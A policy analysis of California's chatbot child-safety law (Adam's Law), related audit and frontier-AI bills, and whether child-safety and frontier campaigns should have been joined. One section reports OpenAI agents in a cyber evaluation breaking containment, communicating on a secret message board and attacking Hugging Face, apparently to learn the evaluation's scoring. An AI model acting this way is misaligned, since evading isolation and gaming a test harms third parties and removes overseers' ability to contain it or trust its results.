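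An operator must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. For apps, it relies mainly on an age signal from the user's phone or computer, which collects an age when someone sets up an account. Where no signal can establish the age, as often happens on the web, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General's proposed regulations under that law would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's statement of age alone. The rules for apps may be easier to evade, because a teenager who set up a phone with a false birth date could presumably pass as an adult.

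Most large operators will probably check ages, because treating every user as a child would subject adults to children's time limits until the operator actually knew they were adults.

Adam's Law requires an operator that admits children to assess a new or substantially changed chatbot before release for risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also describe its tests, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and publish a child safety policy. Adam's Law expressly covers emotional harm if it is severe, whereas critics read the merged initiative as excluding emotional harm.

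Some settings must be on by default for children, and only a parent with a linked account can change them:

- no memory carried from one conversation to the next;
- no push notifications;
- no more than one hour in a single session;
- no more than two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can return to stored conversations, and the text seems to let an operator turn on memory for them if the operator has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening over time. In a letter to Newsom about the bill, OpenAI called memory "integral" to a safe service for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. The law partly addresses this concern for children of all ages, since its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

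When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it can either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. The law named after Adam Raine would therefore not necessarily have required OpenAI to tell his parents that he was in danger. Some news reports suggested a stronger duty. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

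Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others;
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless it is a regulated medical device;
- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material, or simulating romantic interest;
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern;
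- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- using excessive praise, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

Operators must get an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if they launch later, and then every two years. They also need one before releasing a major change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The Attorney General receives a summary and can request the full report only for cause. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers specialist companion apps such as Replika and Nomi.

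Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Under this law, families can sue only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and prohibited outputs, not over a skipped risk assessment or the sale of a child's data.

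Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and nothing delays that deletion until July. This seems to leave a six-month gap in which operators would have neither the old duties nor most of the new ones, though SB 243's suicide protocol for users of all ages would remain. The deletion also removes the minimum of $1,000 per violation that an injured minor could claim when an operator broke the old duties.

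### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

Padilla's office presented the rules on harmful outputs as building on AB 1064. Many of the listed harms are similar, but the legal test is different.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | Adam's Law (enacted 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No access for children if the chatbot could foreseeably cause a listed harm | Access allowed, with reasonable measures against listed harms |
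| Definition of chatbot | Narrower, based on memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | SB 243's broader definition |
| Sexual content | Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Obscene or sexual abuse material, and simulated romantic interest |
| Flattery | Putting validation above accuracy or the child's safety | Excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| Encouraging a child to break the law | Listed | Not listed |
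| Time limits | None | One hour a session and two hours a day by default |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional |
| Families' damages | Actual and punitive | Actual only |

The change to "reasonable measures" addresses Newsom's objection that AB 1064 might ban chatbots for minors, because a company no longer breaks the law merely by offering a model that could give a harmful answer. A family must also show that the company's precautions were inadequate. Under the new wording on flattery, the industry's example of a seven-year-old asking about Santa no longer applies.

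Legislators softened the bill considerably after the Assembly committee's hearing on 1 July. The version before the committee provided for annual audits, punitive damages, yearly public reports by the Attorney General, and notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. A later draft, summarised on CalMatters' page for the bill, also imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. Legislators removed all of these provisions but added the bans on simulated romance and on encouraging emotional reliance. The additions partly satisfied the Children's Advocacy Institute, which had opposed the bill in April and by July was offering support if Padilla strengthened it. Legislators did not add a ban on simulating friendship, which a teachers' union had also wanted.

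OpenAI helped shape these changes, though a year earlier it had been arguing against state-level AI laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI policy executive Ann O'Leary negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, and then welcomed the result. OpenAI said Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were equally involved.

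Forlini also reported that Anthropic had negotiated an exemption from the law because the company does not allow users under 18. Under the statute, however, any operator that excludes minors is exempt from most of the duties but must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. A ban on minors in the terms of service would not be enough to qualify.

In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed the bill unless Padilla amended it, and the American Innovators Network thought the audits and risk assessments too expensive for start-ups. The final text met several of their demands, including those on punitive damages and the definition of flattery. It also removed much of the overlap with SB 243 that TechNet had complained about. TechNet's objection to the time limits still applies. A 17-year-old who uses a general chatbot for schoolwork may need more than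 two hours a day, but only a parent who has linked an account can lift the cap, so teenagers whose parents never link one remain limited, however harmless their use.

Common Sense Media supported the bills without formally sponsoring them. It endorsed them in March, and in May its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026) praised the audits because companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework." It was still listed as a supporter in July. By then it was backing a bill that let children use companion chatbots with safeguards, although in January it had repeated that such products were unsafe for anyone under 18.

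### SB 813, AB 1405 and the missing frontier audit

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. The first sets its own rules for auditors' independence and qualifications. The second omits them and applies only if AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September, so the second version should apply. The legislature's summary of Adam's Law still includes a requirement that lead auditors certify their results under penalty of perjury, but only the first version contains it.

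Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can audit the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. An operator that commissions its first child-safety audit before then could apparently use an unregistered auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Newsom signed the same day as AB 1405, sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems.

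The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

The two laws appear to regulate who may audit AI systems without requiring any frontier developer to hire an auditor. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in 2025 and did not regain it. For now, California requires a large company to have its chatbot independently audited for children's safety, but not its work on catastrophic risk.

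### SB 53 and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

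A cyberattack by agents acting on their own resembles the conduct SB 53 describes, but the break-in seems to have fallen far below the law's thresholds for casualties or damage.

The incident could still have triggered SB 53's duty to report a model that deceives its own developer. The secret message board is good evidence of evasion. OpenAI could claim the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but a hacking test is not obviously a test of whether agents will deceive the company running it. The duty also requires that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is harder to judge, and SB 53 provides no way to measure it.

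Under SB 53, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty if OpenAI's published framework had promised to isolate its agents and the company had failed to do so. The law does not say how securely a company must contain a model during testing, so a framework that promised little would leave the Attorney General with little to enforce.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen its regulation of AI. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Such an order can start work quickly, but agencies can only write rules within powers the legislature has already given them, so it could not restore what SB 53 had left out.

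Newsom also signed AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among the bills signed on 30 September. The law is meant to block one route to catastrophe by regulating companies outside the AI industry, since a person who got a biological weapon's design from a model might still need a gene synthesis company to make the material.

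California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accused the company of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result. The accusation resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care more than anything in SB 53, although that duty covered only much larger harms than this break-in appears to have caused.

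## Did keeping the bills apart help or hurt?

California's frontier and chatbot bills had separate texts and mostly separate sponsors, but many of the same organisations lobbied on both. Any argument that closer cooperation would have produced stronger laws has to account for the cooperation that already existed.

### How separate the two tracks were

Wiener wrote both frontier bills, while Padilla and Bauer-Kahan led on chatbots. In 2026 Bauer-Kahan became the only legislator to lead bills on both subjects, when she carried AB 1405 on AI auditors. The three legislators were not rivals. Wiener voted for both chatbot bills of 2025, and Padilla voted for the early version of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, approved an earlier draft of SB 53 by 10 to 0.

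| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 1064 | Adam's Law (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | Wiener | Wiener | Padilla | Bauer-Kahan | Padilla |
| Encode | Sponsor | Sponsor | Not on the final list of supporters | Supporter | Supporter, but wanted it stronger |
| Common Sense Media | No known position | Supporter | Supporter until September 2025 | Sponsor | Supporter |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed unless amended (July 2026) |

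Encode did the most to connect the two sets of bills. A CalMatters hearing transcript shows that Encode's Adam Billen testified for SB 53 before Bauer-Kahan's committee. Encode was also backing her chatbot bill at the time. The sponsors of the frontier bills also shared staff. Calvin defended SB 1047 in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* in 2024, when he was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and he is now general counsel at Encode.

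Common Sense Media was less involved in the frontier AI bills. It seems to have taken no public position on SB 1047. When the 2024 session ended, Common Sense Media (2024) called a bill on addictive social media feeds probably the year's most important for children. A year later it supported SB 53 and signed a joint letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025) lists 23 supporters of the chatbot bill. At least nine of them also backed SB 53, the frontier AI bill, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, CITED and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute all work on catastrophic risks and registered support for SB 53, but none is on the AB 1064 list. Such lists are incomplete. The committee's list omits Tech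 Oversight California, for example, which Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* names as a supporter. Still, child-safety groups seem to have done more for the frontier AI bill than frontier AI groups did for the chatbot bill.

The main trade associations, including TechNet and CCIA, opposed bills on both frontier AI and companion chatbots. Both sets of bills therefore faced their most persistent opponents even though they were kept separate, but the separation did let individual companies take different positions on different bills.

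### One bill, a package or a shared campaign

Legislators could have put rules for frontier developers and companion chatbots in a single bill, as Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 did. CCIA (2026) objected that SB 5's vague definitions would cover customer service tools and educational platforms, and that the bill treated very different technologies "as functionally equivalent." Anyone who opposes one half of a joint bill has a reason to oppose all of it.

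In a package, the bills would stay separate, but their authors would commit to moving them together. The legislature can also make part of one bill legally depend on another bill taking effect, as it did with AB 1405 and one version of the audit section in Adam's Law. If SB 53 and AB 1064 had each depended on the other, Newsom could not have brought one into force while vetoing the other.

In a shared campaign, organisations lobby for each other's bills, but the bills stay legally separate. This already happened on a modest scale in California. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), sent to Newsom five days before he signed the bill, carried the names of 23 organisations, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and Common Sense Media.

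### The case for keeping them apart

None of the sponsors seems to have published a full defence of separation, so the case for it rests on inferences from the record.

The best evidence that keeping the bills apart helped is Newsom's veto of AB 1064. If SB 53 had included AB 1064's capability test, he could not have struck out the test alone, and he would have had a reason to veto the frontier rules too. Legally tying the two bills together would have carried the same risk, but campaigning for them together would not.

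The danger, however, came from one badly drafted test, not from child safety as a subject. Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day he vetoed AB 1064. According to Encode, in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, his office helped shape the final amendments to SB 53. The office also consulted on the changes to SB 243. If the bills had been joined, it might well have asked for weaker wording on chatbots before the final vote instead of waiting to veto everything. The frontier rules would then have survived, alongside child-safety rules closer to SB 243 than to AB 1064.

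The legal argument for separation is weaker. The state constitution limits each statute to one subject, but California courts apply the rule loosely, requiring only that a bill's parts be reasonably germane to each other or to a common purpose. The state's Supreme Court found a violation in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), but that case involved a long bill whose parts had little in common beyond "fiscal affairs." A combined bill on the safety of widely used AI models would have a much narrower theme and probably satisfy the rule.

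Joining the bills could also have caused trouble in court. Children's online safety laws regulate what companies show or say to users, so they attract First Amendment challenges. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of SB 243 noted that courts had blocked two earlier California laws of this kind. It also quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that even the suicide protocol was a content-based rule, which the state would have to justify under the strictest constitutional test. According to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025), Padilla himself raised possible constitutional and preemption problems at a hearing. Both chatbot bills had severability clauses, which let the rest of a law stand if a court strikes down part of it. A similar clause in a joint bill would have protected the frontier rules from most of this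 risk, but not from delay.

The effect on company support is harder to judge. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. Anthropic had praised disclosure rules in its letter, so a combined bill with AB 1064's product standard and punitive damages would have lost much of its appeal to the company. TechNet, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, opposed AB 1064. But TechNet also had objections to SB 53, which Anthropic backed, so a trade group's position is a poor guide to what each member would do.

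Events in 2026 weaken the argument further. OpenAI supported Adam's Law even though it lets injured children sue. Forlini reported that a year earlier the company had looked favourably on a federal moratorium on state AI laws, while its president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to a political group opposing such laws. OpenAI's later support shows that companies can accept some liability to users, but it doesn't show that they would have done so in September 2025.

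### The case for joining them

Two policy writers have argued for connecting child safety to frontier risks in federal law. In *AI & Child Safety*, Anton Leicht sees concern for children as an opening for broader frontier legislation. He argues that AI policy has not yet split along party lines, so sensible ideas can still win, and that the underlying problem is larger than the harm to any one group.

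Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that separate laws for separate risks will produce a patchwork. He would like federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies' safety practices, with risks to children as one part of that framework.

Brundage's idea is more modest than merging SB 53 with AB 1064. A California law based on it could have required large developers to assess and disclose risks to children as well as catastrophic risks. That would have avoided the capability test and fitted SB 53's method. It would also have given the state information about testing for long conversations, the weakness at the centre of the Raine family's complaint. But disclosure alone would not have given families the right to sue that AB 1064 offered.

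A simpler reason for campaigners to join forces is that parents and bereaved families draw public attention that technical experts rarely get. Frontier advocates had already tried this in September 2024, when ParentsTogether Action (2024) urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 on behalf of what it said were more than 3 million families. It argued that parents were always "playing catch up" with new threats and now had a chance to act early. Newsom vetoed the bill 12 days later. One late letter is a weak test of a shared campaign, but it shows that a parents' group was interested in catastrophic risk even without a chatbot bill.

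In its 2025 letter, the coalition made the link in more detail. It argued that lawmakers had failed to regulate social media in time, that some of the same companies were now leading in AI, and that millions of young people were already using their most advanced systems. It also suggested that rules like SB 53's would have helped the former Facebook employees Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar to speak out sooner. This stretches the comparison, because SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risks and of violations of SB 53 itself, and a similar social media law would not have covered most warnings about teenagers' mental health. The letter also came too late to explain why Newsom signed the bill, since his office had already worked on it.

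Sympathy for children did not decide Newsom's choices either. Lima-Strong reported that his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, appeared with Bauer-Kahan at an event supporting online safety measures in August 2025 and called regulation "essential," but Newsom still vetoed AB 1064. The frontier bill, SB 53, did not need child safety to get through the legislature, since both houses passed it comfortably. On both issues, the obstacle was getting Newsom's signature, which depended more on how a bill was drafted than on the size of its majority.

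Separate bills give a governor room to sign one, reject another and present the result as balance. The clearest example is within the child-safety track, where Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, although the two bills' authors wanted both. There is no comparable evidence that he vetoed AB 1064 to compensate the industry for SB 53, the frontier bill. He had his own reasons to sign SB 53, which followed his working group's report. Project Liberty, in a newsletter summarising Politico's reporting, described both Newsom and Wiener as eager to claim a landmark AI law.

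The loss of independent audits is a better argument for cooperation between the frontier AI and chatbot campaigns. As first drafted, AB 1064 would have required outside audits, impact assessments before and after release, and a system for reporting incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Like SB 53 and SB 243, the bill had lost its audit requirement by the time it reached Newsom. A joint campaign for one audit rule might have made the audits harder to remove, because each group of sponsors could have pointed to the other's need for outside checks.

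That is only a possibility, since the bills lost their audit requirements under different pressures. Common Sense Media and the children's group Fairplay wrote that Bauer-Kahan had narrowed AB 1064 partly because of the state's budget problems. Audit requirements returned in 2026 for chatbots but not for frontier models, and OpenAI's change of strategy probably explains much of the difference. The company had already accepted child-safety audits in its ballot measure with Common Sense Media, and legislators built on that measure, while advocates of frontier-model audits had no such agreement.

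### Federal preemption and the exception for children

The strongest practical reason for the two sides to work together is that Congress could override state AI laws. Several proposals to do so have made an exception for child safety. If Congress adopted one of them, it might block SB 53 but not Adam's Law.

In mid-2025 the US Senate considered a moratorium on state AI regulation. Common Sense Media called it "irresponsible and indefensible." Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety, briefly agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a version that exempted some child-safety laws. She abandoned the deal after advocates warned that the exemption was too weak, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. State officials of both parties had also opposed it, so child safety was only one reason for its defeat. But if the exemption had satisfied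 Blackburn, frontier advocates could have lost an important ally while SB 53 was still before the California legislature.

In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state AI rules, but not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. He made no such exception for frontier safety laws. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the child safety exception does not expressly apply to the task force. An executive order cannot by itself invalidate a state law, so SB 53 remained in force.

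In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that again called for measures to protect children. Many child-safety advocates thought it too weak, according to The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026). A new group, the Alliance for a Better Future, planned to spend at least $10 million that year pushing for stronger laws.

Putting frontier rules into a child-safety bill would offer little protection against federal preemption. Congress can override particular provisions, and a court would look at what each section regulates, so a duty to assess the risk of biological weapons would not count as a child-safety law just because it was in the same bill as a chatbot rule. A shared campaign could do more, but only if child-safety groups refused to support a federal deal that protected their own laws and overrode the frontier ones,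 and they are not obliged to refuse.

### What child-safety groups stand to gain or lose

Child-safety groups have their own reasons to want allies among organisations that work on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. These organisations know how companies test models, what an outside evaluator needs to see and how employees can report problems safely. That knowledge applies equally to a chatbot whose safeguards fail over a long conversation. Encode's request for a stronger Adam's Law is one example of the help they can offer, and more such help would also make the relationship less one-sided.

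The alliance also has drawbacks for child-safety advocates. Their case rests on harm to named children and on products that parents recognise, and opponents could use disputed forecasts about future AI to make it look speculative. A joint bill might also apply the high thresholds meant for catastrophes to ordinary harms. Critics of the ballot measure raised a similar objection, that its focus on "severe harms" would leave out emotional distress.

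These groups can offer a partner public trust, which AI companies also want. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*) that building trust was important for the company's "societal license" to operate, and that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers. The resulting deal between OpenAI and Common Sense Media divided child-safety advocates. CITED and Tech Oversight California, which had both supported SB 53, attacked it. Frontier AI groups looking for a child-safety partner would therefore have to choose among organisations that disagree about how far to bargain with AI companies.

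Child-safety groups also don't depend on frontier AI advocates for allies. Fox News described the Alliance for a Better Future as campaigning for children, workers and creators together. Those causes involve harms that people can already see, and they may appeal more to conservative voters than warnings about losing control of AI do.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York is the closest comparison, because parents there campaigned openly for a frontier law. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 resembled SB 53 but was stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 allowed 15 days for most incidents. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

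In December 2025, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project sent Governor Kathy Hochul a letter from more than 150 parents asking her to sign the bill unchanged. Some of the parents had lost children to harms they linked to chatbots or social media. Hochul signed the bill that month, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that moved it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

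The parents may have helped to get the bill signed, but they did not stop Hochul from weakening it. She was also under pressure from the industry, and Trump had issued his executive order only days earlier. California's SB 53 had also given her a milder model to copy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Wiener made it easier for other states to act by passing a frontier bill that companies could accept, but he also gave their governors a reason to ask for weaker requirements.
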